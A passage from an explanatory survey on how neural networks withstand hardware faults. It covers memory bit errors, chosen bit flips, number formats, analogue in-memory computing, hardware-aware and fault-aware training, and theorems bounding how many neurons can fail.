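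The second chip's errors ran along the columns of the memory. Each row in the group's error maps has 128 bits, enough for 16 weights, so a column holds the same bit position of every sixteenth weight. A bad column at the top bit of a weight therefore damages the most important bit of thousands of weights. Networks trained with clipping and bit errors still had low classification error, 7.34% on the second chip and 8.63% on the third. The random error model therefore predicted the performance of networks trained on random errors fairly well, but it greatly underestimated the harm to the network trained without them on two of the three chips.

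An engineer might instead train the network on the exact error pattern of the chip it will run on, but this can fail when the voltage changes. One network trained on a fixed pattern with a bit error rate of 2.5% had a test error of 7.87% on that pattern. When the bit error rate was reduced to 1%, as a higher voltage would do, its test error rose to 14.14%, even though all the remaining bit errors had been present in training.

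### A dangerous bit in almost every second weight

All of these figures are averages over errors that fall without regard to what a bit does. Hong and colleagues instead asked what the most harmful single flip can do. They tested 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights and measured the relative accuracy drop:

relative accuracy drop = (fault-free accuracy − accuracy with the flip) / fault-free accuracy.

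They called a weight or other parameter vulnerable if flipping a single one of its bits could reduce accuracy by more than 10% in relative terms. For ResNet-50, which has a fault-free accuracy of 76.13%, this means accuracy below 68.5%.

Hong and colleagues found that between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable in most of the networks, with similar shares in small and large designs. In one small network, 99% were vulnerable. That network used an activation function that lets negative values through, whereas ReLU turns even a very large negative sum into zero, which masks many of the errors.

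The researchers tested every bit of every parameter only in the eight networks for handwritten digits. For the ImageNet networks, they tested one bit in each of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters, using a tenth of the validation images. The 47.8% result for ResNet-50 has a sampling error of less than a percentage point. It may still be too low, because a parameter would count as safe if its only dangerous bit was one they did not test.

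These shares can be consistent with the low failure rates for random flips, because a vulnerable weight may have only one dangerous bit among its 32. If 45% of the weights have exactly one, a random flip hits a dangerous bit with probability 0.45/32, or about 1.4%. This is not far from the 2% to 3% failure rates in random campaigns on 32-bit weights, given that the studies used different thresholds for failure.

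The same calculation casts doubt on how widely an earlier result applies. Hong and colleagues cite an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 parameters reduced a network's accuracy by no more than 5%. If 1.4% of random flips are dangerous, 2,600 flips would include about 36 dangerous ones, and the network would almost certainly lose more accuracy than that. The errors in that experiment were probably milder than random flips in 32-bit floating-point weights, perhaps because the network used a different number format.

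### Why the average says little about the worst case

ResNet-50 has about 820 million weight bits. Even if flipping a bit lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points on average, about 1.1 million of those bits could each lower it by 75 points, nearly all of the network's accuracy. A random sample can show that such dangerous bits are rare, but an attacker needs to flip only one of them.

The gap between random and chosen errors widens when several bits flip together, because a random campaign can test only a tiny share of the possible combinations. Stutz and colleagues compared random and chosen flips in the same kind of 8-bit network. About 440,000 random flips raised SimpleNet's classification error to 32%, whereas 160 chosen flips raised it to 91%, no better than guessing. They also trained a digit-recognition network on random errors to withstand a bit error rate of 20%, or about 1.7 million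 wrong bits, yet 160 chosen flips raised its classification error to 70%.

Training on random bit errors still helps against chosen ones. With 160 chosen flips, SimpleNet's error rate was 20.48% after weight clipping alone and 14.66% after clipping and random bit error training. With 320 flips, the rates were 60.76% and 33.86%, and training directly on chosen errors lowered the rate further, to 26.22%. With 640 flips, however, all of these networks misclassified more than three quarters of the images.

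A worst-case test measures only the most harmful flips that its search found, so its result is a lower limit on the possible harm. An older search for 320 harmful flips raised the error of a clipped SimpleNet to 24.96%, and the group's own search raised it to 60.76%. A better search might find even more harmful flips, so a network that passes the test may still be vulnerable.

### Sign bits and number formats

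An average for one bit position can be misleading, as results for the sign bit show. In the accelerator study by Li and colleagues, random sign flips did almost no harm. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) examined 48 ImageNet classifiers and found that, for many of them, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. In ResNet-50, however, two chosen sign flips caused a relative accuracy drop of 99.8%. From a starting accuracy of 76%, that would leave about 0.15%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes.

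A sign flip leaves the weight's magnitude unchanged, so the damage cannot come from the enormous values that flipped exponent bits produce. A check for unusually large weights would miss a sign flip.

Integer formats reduce the harm a single error can do. Hong and colleagues found that storing the weights of a digit-recognition network in few bits lowered the share of vulnerable parameters from 50% to between 1% and 2%. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, compared formats on a physical memory chip. They stored the weights of four ImageNet classifiers as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers, then disturbed the chip with electromagnetic pulses.

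After a single pulse, the floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy. The integer versions generally lost less, and an 8-bit VGG-11 still classified around 70% of the images correctly, close to its normal accuracy. Breier and colleagues consider 8-bit integers the best compromise. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and a single bit flip can change it by half its range.

Network size may matter as well as format. Breier and colleagues cite another experiment with electromagnetic pulses in which compact 8-bit networks lost up to 40% accuracy, while larger ones did better. They also cite an attack in which about 13 chosen flips brought an integer network's accuracy close to zero. An 8-bit format therefore limits the damage from one random error but protects much less against several chosen ones.

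### Protecting the stored weights

Several protections leave a trained network's weights as they are. Stutz and colleagues list circuits that briefly raise the memory voltage, replace faulty weights with zero, or keep the most important bits in sturdier cells. All take extra energy or chip area, which offsets some of the saving from the lower voltage. Limiting activations can also help. Replacing ReLU with a version capped at 6 reduced the share of vulnerable parameters in an AlexNet from 47% to 3%, although Hong and colleagues warn that such changes often require retraining the network.

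Protecting only the most dangerous bits requires less overhead than protecting every bit. Galil and colleagues report that guarding a small share of the sign bits makes networks substantially more resistant to chosen sign flips. But an attacker may also be able to flip exponent bits, so the protection has to cover every kind of flip the attacker could cause.

Another approach, used in *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026), is to add a small second network that takes the class scores as input and predicts whether a corrupted weight has caused a wrong answer. It relies on patterns that the scores normally follow. In the paper's example with handwritten digits, an intact network that classifies an image as a 7 usually gives 6 the lowest score. After a bit flip, the network classified a 5 as a 7 but gave 6 one of the highest scores, which revealed the error.

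The second network learns these patterns from simulated bit flips, and the original network needs no retraining. In tests with five classifiers, including ResNet-50, the second network detected single errors with over 90% accuracy. That may not be enough where errors are rare, because if it wrongly flagged even 5% of an intact network's correct answers, nearly all alarms would be false. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained it only on pictures that the intact network classifies correctly, so it may flag the original network's ordinary mistakes as damage to the weights.

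## Analogue distortion and training for imperfect hardware

At low voltage, a digital memory returns a few wrong bits among many correct ones. Analogue in-memory hardware uses the memory cells themselves to multiply, and almost every weight stored in them is always slightly wrong.

### Multiplying with currents

An analogue chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it. The cells form a grid with one row per input and one column per neuron. The chip applies each input to its row as a voltage, and the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage. All the cells in a column feed one wire, so their currents add up without an adder circuit. If two cells in a column have conductances of 2 and 3 microsiemens and receive 0.4 and 0.5 volts, the wire carries 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 microamperes. A conductance cannot be negative,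 so many designs use two cells per weight and subtract one current from the other.

A digital-to-analogue converter turns each input into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns each column's current back into a number. Large layers need several grids, and the chip adds their results digitally. The ImageNet version of ResNet-50 uses 149 grids of 512 by 512 cells, according to *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023).

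Analogue compute-in-memory accelerators save energy by computing where the weights are stored instead of moving them. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites projections of 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100 graphics processor for networks that fit on the chip.

### Where the errors come from

- **Programming noise:** writing a weight leaves the conductance slightly off its target, and the error stays until the next write.
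- **Read noise:** the conductance fluctuates, so the same input gives a slightly different current each time.
- **Drift:** in phase-change memory, a common type, the conductance falls after programming. The fall slows down, so cells change about as much between one second and one hour as between one hour and one year.
- **IR-drop:** the wires have resistance, so some cells receive less voltage than they should, especially when currents are large.
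- **Limited converter precision:** the converters round every value and clip those outside a fixed range.

In the hardware model of Rasch and colleagues, a full-strength input on the largest possible weight adds 1 to a column's sum, and the output converter covers sums from −10 to 10. The converter's steps are 0.08 wide with 8 bits and 0.32 wide with 6 bits. Together, the errors in this model amount to about 15% of the size of a layer's output, roughly the effect of rounding the weights or inputs to 4 bits.

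By contrast, when 1% of the bits in SimpleNet's memory flipped, 92% of the weights stayed exactly right, while some of the others moved by half their range. Analogue errors are mostly small, and independent ones partly cancel in a long sum, as the errors of an unbiased approximate multiplier do. But an engineer cannot list analogue errors in a table, because they differ from chip to chip and, with read noise, from run to run. Limits on activations, such as Ranger's, should do little against these errors, since few values leave their normal range. Drift does not cancel, because it shrinks all the weights, but the chip can undo much of it by multiplying the outputs by a constant.

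### Hardware-aware training

Hardware-aware training adapts a network to these errors before it reaches a chip. It runs in ordinary software:

1. Take a batch of training images and convert the current weights into simulated conductances.
2. Add a random draw of the hardware's errors.
3. Run the images through the distorted network and measure its mistakes.
4. Calculate how each weight should change to reduce the mistakes, and apply the changes to the clean weights, not to the distorted copy.
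5. Repeat with the next batch and a new draw of errors.
6. Program the finished weights onto simulated chips with fresh errors, several times over, and average the accuracy.

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and the first draw adds 0.03, so the network runs with 0.53. If the training update is then a decrease of 0.01, it applies to the clean weight, which becomes 0.49. The next draw might subtract 0.02, so the network runs with 0.47. Because the error keeps changing, training cannot compensate for any particular error and has to find weights that work across a range of values. Random bit error training follows the same steps with flipped bits.

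Drift is harder to include in training because it depends on how long after programming the chip will run the network. *Optimised weight programming for analogue memory-based deep neural networks* (2022) left it out for this reason. Other groups simulate drift by picking a random time after programming when they sample the other errors.

### Which distortions training can absorb

Fang and Wang (2026) tested this method on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 in *A Controlled Diagnostic Study of Hardware-Induced Distortions in Hardware-Aware Training*. Their simulated hardware has read noise, drift, IR-drop and 8-bit converters. Its conductances vary by 10%, and 10% of its cells are stuck. Without compensation, the network's accuracy was 35.77%. They then varied one distortion at a time and left the others at their default strength.

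The stuck cells probably cause much of that initial loss. The hardware model of Rasch and colleagues normally has no stuck cells, and a similar network, ResNet-32, kept 86.86% accuracy on it without retraining. The 35.77% starting point is therefore harsher than is typical for analogue hardware.

| Distortion | Effect on training | Does training compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Read noise | Stable | Yes, to near-ideal accuracy |
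| Programming variation and drift | Stable | Yes |
| IR-drop, simplified model | Stable | Yes |
| Stuck cells | Stable, but stuck weights cannot adapt | At moderate fault rates, if enough other weights can take over |
| IR-drop, detailed model with strong coupling | Wildly varying weight updates | No |
| Converter rounding | No useful weight updates | Not without a substitute slope |

Much of this follows from how training works. Training adjusts a weight *w* using the slope, the rate at which the output changes with *w*. For the product *wx*, the slope is *x*. Read noise *e* turns the product into (*w* + *e*)*x*, whose slope is still *x*. If the hardware scales the weight by a factor *a*, the slope becomes *ax*, which has the correct sign as long as *a* is positive. A stuck cell gives the same current whatever *w* is, so its slope is zero. Rounding gives a slope of zero everywhere except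 at the jumps between steps, which is also a problem when retraining for approximate multipliers.

Training usually handles rounding by applying it in the forward pass and treating its slope as 1 when computing gradients. On the same 8-bit converters, a network trained this way reached 89.28% accuracy and one trained without rounding reached 89.36%. There was nothing to compensate for at 8 bits, so a distortion that training cannot correct may still be harmless. At 2 bits, in a test on CIFAR-100, accuracy collapsed even with the substitute slope.

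Fang and Wang conclude that the structure of a distortion matters more than its size. They limit the claim to the plain version of the method and one network design, and do not expect the same thresholds elsewhere. Specialized training or calibration might still cope with strongly coupled IR-drop. IR-drop may also matter less in practice than it appears to in the table, because Rasch and colleagues had to make it 11.7 times as strong to raise the total error in their model from 15% to 20%.

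### Larger networks and physical chips

Rasch and colleagues applied hardware-aware training to 11 networks for images, speech and language, using noise measurements from real phase-change memory. The table shows the accuracy of their six image classifiers, all on ImageNet except the first two.

| Network | Digital | Original weights: 1 hour / 1 year | Retrained weights: 1 hour / 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
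| ResNet-32 (CIFAR-10) | 94.20% | 86.86% / 81.51% | 93.01% / 91.45% |
| WideResNet-16 (CIFAR-100) | 80.00% | 74.89% / 69.42% | 80.22% / 78.88% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.50% | 62.02% / 52.39% | 68.41% / 66.57% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 63.49% / 53.75% | 75.17% / 72.79% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43% | 64.41% / 46.27% | 73.04% / 69.15% |
| WideResNet-50 | 78.47% | 65.86% / 53.46% | 76.24% / 73.29% |

The original weights had some help, since a brief run of 1,000 batches adjusted the digital scale factors and batch normalization around them.

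To compare tasks, the group rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored 0% and the digital network scored 100%. On this scale, retraining reduced the average accuracy loss after one hour from 11.3% to 1.1%. But for two language networks, the figures before and after retraining come from different sets of tasks. Without those two, the average loss fell from 8.4% to 1.1%.

These results come from simulations, and evidence from physical chips covers smaller systems. Rasch and colleagues cite an experiment in which similar training greatly improved a nine-layer ResNet on analogue hardware, but leave open whether the larger networks would do as well. Karfakis and Gupta cite a 2025 demonstration of ALBERT, a compact language network, on a 14-nanometre analogue chip. *A Dual‐Programmable 2M NOR Flash Architecture for Energy‐Efficient In‐Memory Computing* (2026) uses currents measured in flash memory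 cells, but only to calculate one fully connected layer.

### Rearranging a frozen network

One large weight can make a whole grid less precise. The largest weight has to fit within the range of conductances, so the others share a small part of that range, where noise is large relative to their values. Rasch and colleagues found that their retrained networks had fewer such outliers. Karfakis and Gupta spread out the large values without training.

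They multiply the weight matrix *W* by a rotation *R* before storing it, and undo the rotation digitally afterwards:

*Wx* = *R*ᵀ(*RW*)*x*.

Without hardware errors, the result is exactly the same. Suppose one of 16 outputs is 10 and the rest are 0. The rotation turns these into 16 values of 2.5 or −2.5, so the converter only has to cover a quarter of the range and can use finer steps. A similar rotation evens out the inputs. The method also subtracts each input's average beforehand and adds the average's known contribution back digitally.

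In simulations with 6-bit output converters, the accuracy of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 fell from 84.5% to 37.4% one day after programming, while the rearranged version reached 82.9%. For ResNet-50 on phase-change memory, accuracy was 61.3% without changes, 73.7% after rearrangement and 74.7% after hardware-aware training. On another type of memory, rearrangement did slightly better than hardware-aware training. The method needs sample inputs to set the averages and ranges, and it increases the number of operations by less than 1%.

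The stored numbers change, as they do in ALWANN's weight adjustment, but the network still computes the same function. The 37.4% therefore reflects how the weights were laid out on the grid, and is weak evidence of how much error the trained function can tolerate.

### Fault-aware training for digital chips

The same idea works for digital faults. In *FAT*, Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues (2020) trained networks for FPGAs, using very few bits per number. In their design, one faulty processing element can make a whole channel (a feature map) output the same value everywhere, so an extra layer replaces randomly chosen channels with a constant during training. The method worked best when they injected these faults into only one layer per pass through the training images.

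The group then tested every channel at every possible stuck value. For a CIFAR-10 network with 1-bit weights and activations, this meant 3,840 faults, few enough to find the true worst case for this fault model. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 84.57% without faults and 50.83% with the worst fault. Fault-aware training raised these figures to 85.07% and 81.26%. It also saves hardware, because keeping the worst-case error of a 2-bit network at 13.84% requires triplicating only two channels, compared with 278 after ordinary training.

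*Improved robustness of FPGA dataflow accelerators for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Noto, 2025) extended the method to trained networks. The fault model replaces a random share of the activations with other values. Starting at the full error rate can ruin the training, so fine-tuning begins at a 1% error rate and raises it by one percentage point per pass until it reaches the target.

Noto also ran a 2-bit network on an FPGA with a built-in circuit that flips bits. With 1% of the top bits flipped, the ordinary network reached 67.61% accuracy on the board and 67.22% in software, while the fine-tuned network reached 85.76% on the board and 85.69% in software. The software imitated the circuit's fault pattern, so the match confirms that it simulates that circuit accurately but does not show that radiation or wear would cause the same errors.

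### Faults that were not in training

Noto's results for a 4-bit ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 show how far tolerance extends to other error rates.

| Activations replaced in the test | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned at 1% | Fine-tuned at 5% | Fine-tuned at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.45% | 90.71% | 89.71% | 87.94% |
| 1% | 84.04% | 89.06% | 89.07% | 87.60% |
| 5% | 17.68% | 58.91% | 84.57% | 85.41% |
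| 10% | 10.16% | 12.94% | 54.35% | 76.66% |

Fine-tuning at a 1% fault rate helps a great deal at 5% but hardly at all at 10%. Training for the highest rate also protects against all the lower ones, but it reduces accuracy by 2.5 points when there are no faults.

Training on one kind of fault can also give partial tolerance to another. Zahid and colleagues compared their method with Dropout2D, an existing training technique that sets random channels to zero. Dropout2D protected about as well as their method against stuck channels, even those stuck at large values. They then tested a different fault, in which one pixel position is stuck in all channels. For a network with 1-bit weights and 2-bit activations, the worst-case accuracy was 64.93% after ordinary training, 82.48% after Dropout2D and 86.55% after training on this fault. Zahid and colleagues stress that the training faults should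 match the hardware, but Dropout2D gave about four fifths of the benefit of matched training in this network and about a third in the fully 1-bit network.

For analogue hardware, Rasch and colleagues report that training with noise from phase-change memory generally worked better than training with other kinds of noise, even when they tested the network on a model of resistive memory. These methods all vary the errors during training. A network trained on one fixed pattern can come to depend on it. Stutz and colleagues saw this when their network got worse after some of the bit errors were removed.

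### When to retrain before testing

Testing a frozen network measures one set of weights laid out in one way, while testing after retraining measures what the network's design can reach on that hardware with that training method. The two tests can rank the same options in opposite order. After a year of simulated drift, DenseNet-121 is 6 points behind ResNet-18 with the original weights but 2.6 points ahead with retrained ones. Retraining can also reverse the ranking of number formats. When Noto replaced a quarter of the activations in the first layer of MobileNetV1, the 2-bit version kept 87.90% accuracy while the 8-bit version fell to 19.05%. After fine-tuning at a 5% error rate, the 2-bit version reached 88.26% and the 8-bit version reached 91.29%.

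The frozen test is appropriate when the network can't be retrained, for example because the training data are missing. The retrained test suits a designer who is still choosing the network, number format or converters, as long as the errors are predictable and similar on every chip. Hardware-aware training is then needed only once per chip family, whereas retraining around broken units must be repeated for each chip.

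A poor result after retraining may come from the training itself. When Noto fine-tuned an 8-bit ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 at a 5% error rate, the network's fault-free accuracy fell from 66.45% to 10.59%, although the 4-bit version still reached 62.25%. Fine-tuning the same 8-bit network at a 1% error rate raised its accuracy to 67.71%, so a gentler schedule might have produced a usable network at 5% too.

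## How many neurons can fail: the theory of fault tolerance

An injection test covers only the faults that someone tried, whether or not the network was retrained for its hardware. Testing every combination of faults soon becomes impractical, since even a network with 50 weights can lose seven of them in about 100 million ways. A theorem can cover all the combinations. Researchers began looking for such theorems after decades of argument over whether neural networks naturally withstand damage.

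### The analogy with the brain

The brain loses cells throughout life without any noticeable effect on walking or understanding speech. Engineers modelled artificial neural networks loosely on the brain, and many expected these networks to be just as resilient. In *Operational Fault Tolerance of CMAC Networks*, Carter, Rudolph and Nucci observed that people often cited fault tolerance as an inherent property of neural networks, based mostly on anecdotes about pattern recognition.

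The analogy is still in use. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, start from the brain's ability to keep working after a stroke, and run each artificial neuron on its own microcontroller. They report that accuracy holds when up to 15% of the neurons fail, which is three of the 20 hidden neurons in their network.

The case for inherent tolerance rests on redundancy, or having more parts than the task needs. A network with more neurons than the minimum is over-provisioned, and the hope is that the others can cover for any that fail. Two outcomes could count as success. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) defines graceful degradation as a gradual loss of performance instead of a sudden collapse, and fault tolerance as continued operation to specification. A classifier whose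 accuracy falls from 90% to 87% and then to 83% as neurons fail is degrading gracefully, but if its specification requires 88%, it does not tolerate even the first failure.

Early results conflicted. Kulakov and colleagues cite a study in which a Hopfield network, a kind of memory that completes partial patterns, withstood losses of up to 40%. *Fault tolerance of neural associative memories* examined the same kind of network and concluded that neural structures are not by definition fault tolerant. Tolerance depended heavily on the assumed fault model and on what the network had stored. Emmerson and Damper (1993), in *Determining and improving the fault tolerance of multilayer perceptrons*, damaged pattern-recognition networks and saw some graceful degradation.

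### Spare neurons that give no protection

Segee (1992), in *Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks*, called the belief that neural networks are inherently fault tolerant "simply not true". He trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to reproduce the sine function, then set one weight at a time to zero. Losing the most important weight raised the network's root-mean-square error by between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on the training method. The damaged network was therefore less accurate than a device that always outputs zero, which has an error of about 0.7 on this task.

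Segee removed the least useful neuron every 500 rounds of training until only 30 of the network's 100 neurons were left. The smaller network was about as sensitive to lost weights as the full one, so the 70 spare neurons had offered almost no protection. Ordinary training reduces the error on the examples but doesn't control how much the network depends on each weight, so the network can end up relying mostly on a few of them.

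Segee got much better results with radial basis function networks, in which each neuron responds only to inputs near its own centre. Doubling the number of neurons roughly halved the weights, and about twice as many neurons could fail before the error reached a given level. He also warned against judging a network by its average response to single faults. Adding neurons that do nothing improves this average, because losing them is harmless, but it doesn't make the network more fault tolerant.

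Spreading a computation over more weights can also make some faults worse. Carter and colleagues studied CMAC, a network that adds up a fixed number of stored weights for each input, and found that using more weights per input reduced the harm from lost weights but increased the harm from weights stuck at a large value. Suppose the correct output is 1. With four weights of 0.25 each, losing one causes an error of 0.25, while with 16 weights of 0.0625 the error is only 0.0625. But if a weight sticks at 2, the error is 1.75 with four weights and about 1.94 with 16. The stuck weight also affects more inputs in the 16-weight network, because each weight contributes to more of them.

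Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, made a similar distinction for analogue circuits, where a neuron stuck at a supply voltage can do much more damage than one whose output drops to zero. To limit the damage, they added many more neurons and restricted each one's contribution to a small fraction of the output.

Piuri (2001), in *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that even single errors had a substantial effect and that retraining the network with the fault in place did not remove all of the error.

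### A theorem for one layer

*When Neurons Fail* (El Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2017) examines how many neurons a network can lose without being retrained, when nothing is known about how it was trained. It treats each neuron as a separate physical part that can fail on its own, as in brain-inspired chips.

Networks can contain neurons whose failure is harmless because nobody knows the smallest number that would suffice. Training examples reveal the target function at only a limited number of points, so designers build networks that are larger and more accurate than necessary. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui measure over-provisioning by this surplus accuracy. The user needs the output to stay within *ε* of the target, and the intact network stays within a smaller distance *ε*′.

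Their first theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer and a single output. Each hidden neuron puts out a value between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies these values by its output weights and adds them up. If *w*ₘ is the size of the largest output weight, the network stays within *ε* of the target after any *f* neurons go silent, provided that

*f* ≤ (*ε* − *ε*′) / *w*ₘ.

In the proof, a silent neuron outputs 0 instead of a value of at most 1, so losing it changes the network's output by at most *w*ₘ. Losing *f* neurons changes the output by at most *f* × *w*ₘ. The intact network was already up to *ε*′ away from the target, so the total error is at most *ε*′ + *f* × *w*ₘ, which the condition keeps at or below *ε*.

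Suppose *ε* is 0.05, *ε*′ is 0.01 and the largest weight is 0.002. The surplus accuracy is 0.04, so any 0.04/0.002 = 20 neurons can fail, whatever the input. If every weight is 0.002, the network needs at least 500 neurons to reach an output of 1, so 20 neurons are at most 4% of the layer. With 1,000 neurons and weights of 0.001, 40 can fail, which is still 4%. Segee saw the same pattern when he doubled his radial basis function networks.

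The theorem also explains why Segee's sine network is fragile. If its neurons output values between 0 and 1, losing one weight can raise the error by 1.4 only if some output weight is at least 1.4. With a weight that large and a surplus accuracy of 0.04, the theorem allows no failures, however many spare neurons the network has.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the bound tight, meaning that one more failure could push the error past the limit. That happens only if the failed neurons all have the largest weight and are nearly fully active, on an input where the intact network's error is at its greatest and in the same direction as the error the failures add. For a particular network, adding up the largest weights may show that more neurons can fail than the theorem allows. If one weight is 0.03 and the rest are 0.0005, the theorem allows one failure, but any 21 neurons can fail, since their weights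 total at most 0.03 + 20 × 0.0005 = 0.04.

### Neurons that send wrong values

In distributed computing terms, a neuron that stops sending values has crashed, and one that sends arbitrary values is Byzantine. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that no network can tolerate even one Byzantine neuron if it can send values of any size. However small the neuron's output weight is, a large enough value pushes the network's result past any limit, and the other neurons cannot compensate because their outputs never exceed 1.

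A flipped exponent bit comes close to this case. Even in the 16-bit floating-point format, if an activation of 0.5 feeds the output through a weight of 0.002, flipping the activation's top exponent bit moves the output by about 65, far more than the surplus accuracy of 0.04.

The result changes if something limits the value a neuron can send. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui take their limit, *C*, from the capacity of biological synapses, and the condition becomes *f* ≤ (*ε* − *ε*′) / (*C* × *w*ₘ). With *C* = 10, the example network can withstand two Byzantine neurons. (The published proof counts the whole value sent as the error, instead of its difference from the correct value. A neuron that sends −10 in place of 1 is off by 11, so the formula is safe only if faulty values cannot be negative.)

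On a digital chip, an activation limit such as Ranger's can serve as *C*. If the limit equals the normal maximum of 1 and values cannot be negative, a wrong value can differ from the correct one by at most 1. A Byzantine neuron is then no worse than a silent one, and the example network can again lose 20 neurons. Ordinary ReLU has no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover it without such a cap. *FT-ClipAct* (2019), which also clips activations, observed unusually large values in AlexNet when many weight bits flipped.

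### How errors grow through several layers

In a deeper network, a faulty neuron passes its error to every neuron in the next layer. Each of these multiplies the error by a weight and applies its activation function, which can enlarge it by at most the function's steepest slope, *K*. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, *K* is 1/4. All the neurons in that layer then pass their errors on together. With *N* working neurons in the layer, the worst-case error grows by a factor of

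*N* × *w*ₘ × *K*,

where *w*ₘ is now the largest weight entering that layer. With 100 neurons, a largest weight of 0.2 and a slope of 1/4, the factor is 5, and after four such layers the bound is 625 times as large. With a largest weight of 0.04, the factor is 1 and the bound does not grow at all. Smaller weights and gentler slopes therefore give more protection, but El Mhamdi and Guerraoui note that they can also make learning slower and require more neurons.

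They use the same reasoning for chips that compute every neuron slightly inaccurately. If 500 neurons with output weights of 0.002 are each off by up to 0.01, the output is off by at most 500 × 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.01. The output error reaches this limit only if all the neurons' errors push the output in the same direction, as they can with a biased approximate multiplier. Independent, unbiased errors of typical size 0.01 would give a typical output error of about 0.00045.

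The multi-layer bound can be far from what ordinarily happens. In VGG-11, for example, flips in the first layer spread widely but hardly changed the network's accuracy. The bound does not account for masking by pooling or ReLU, and it assumes that all the errors add up without cancelling. It is also an unreliable guide to which layers need protection. Whenever the growth factor is above 1, the bound is largest for faults in the earliest layers, but in AlexNet the fully connected layers at the end were the most vulnerable.

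### From a function value to a class

The theorem concerns how far a network's output moves, but a classifier's answer changes only if another class overtakes the highest-scoring one. How far the scores can move without changing the answer depends on the margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

Treat each class score as the output of a one-layer network. If *f* neurons go silent, every score moves by at most *f* × *w*ₘ. In the worst case the top score falls by that amount and a rival rises by the same amount, so the gap shrinks by 2 × *f* × *w*ₘ. The predicted class cannot change if

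*f* < margin / (2 × *w*ₘ).

The distance *ε*′ from the target does not matter here, because the faulty run is compared with the fault-free run, not with the target. Suppose "truck" scores 0.70, "bird" comes second with 0.30, and the largest weight is 0.002. The margin is 0.40, so no set of 99 silent neurons can change the answer. For a blurred picture with a margin of 0.05, the guarantee covers only 12 silent neurons.

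The margins on a set of test pictures limit the mismatch rate. Twenty silent neurons can shrink a margin by at most 0.08. If 5% of the pictures have margins of 0.08 or less, at most 5% of the predictions can change, whichever 20 neurons fail. An injection campaign with randomly chosen neurons should find a lower rate, because it will rarely pick the worst set for any picture. A deliberate search for harmful sets gives a lower limit on the worst-case rate, and the theorem gives an upper limit.

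Margins may also explain part of the early disagreement. The encouraging anecdotes came mostly from pattern recognition, where a network with a large margin can still choose the right class despite a considerable error in its output. Segee and Carter's group measured errors in the function value instead. Carter and colleagues trained CMAC on a function that jumps from one value to another, which resembles a boundary between two classes. Losing a large weight at the jump shifted the jump or produced a second one. In a classifier, only inputs near the boundary would have changed class.

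The formula depends on the ratio of the margin to the largest weight, so multiplying all the output weights by ten doesn't change its result. This fits a finding by Stutz and colleagues, who trained networks with weight clipping, scaled the weights back up, and found that the networks stayed robust.

### Random failures

Hardware faults are seldom concentrated in the most important neurons, so a bound on random failures may be more useful than one on the worst case. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) assume that each neuron stops producing output independently with a small probability *p*. They call a network (*ε*, *δ*)-fault tolerant if the probability that failures increase its loss by *ε* or more is at most *δ*.

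Calculating the average error exactly would mean considering every possible set of failed neurons, and the group proves that even a good approximation is NP-hard in general, meaning that no fast method is known that works for every network. They therefore estimate the effect of each failure from the slope of the output. If *g*ᵢ is the estimated change from losing neuron *i* alone, then

mean error ≈ *p* × Σ*g*ᵢ, variance ≈ *p* × Σ*g*ᵢ².

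Two networks with 1,000 neurons each show why both the mean and the standard deviation of the error matter. Every neuron outputs 1. One network averages all its neurons, so each failure lowers the output by 0.001. The other copies a single neuron and ignores the remaining 999. If each neuron fails with probability *p* = 0.001, the mean error is −0.001 for both networks. The standard deviation is 0.001 for the averaging network but about 0.032 for the other, which loses its whole output once in a thousand cases and otherwise has no error.

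Given the mean and variance, a tail bound guarantees a limit on how often a random quantity is far from its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, a deviation of ten standard deviations or more has a probability of at most 1%. The averaging network's output therefore falls by 0.011 or more in at most 1% of cases.

For a single layer, the 2017 theorem can give a tighter bound than the probabilistic method. A drop of more than 0.011 requires at least 12 silent neurons, and the chance of that is below one in a billion if one neuron fails on average. The probabilistic method is more useful in deep networks, where El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider worst-case bounds too pessimistic because they can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

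The estimate assumes that failures are rare, with *p* no higher than about 0.001, and that each layer has at least about 100 neurons. It also assumes that neighbouring neurons compute similar functions, so that a wider network is a finer-grained version of a narrower one. The slope method can fail for ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, so a guarantee for a ReLU network needs further justification.

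More importantly for digital accelerators, the theorem covers neurons that stop producing output, not ones that produce huge values. Flipped exponent bits are rare, but the changes they cause are far too large for an estimate based on small changes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also propose running several copies of a network and taking the median of their outputs, which helps with extreme values. If three copies return 0.50, 0.51 and 10^35, the median is 0.51, while the mean is about 3 × 10^34.

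### Calculating which values are harmful

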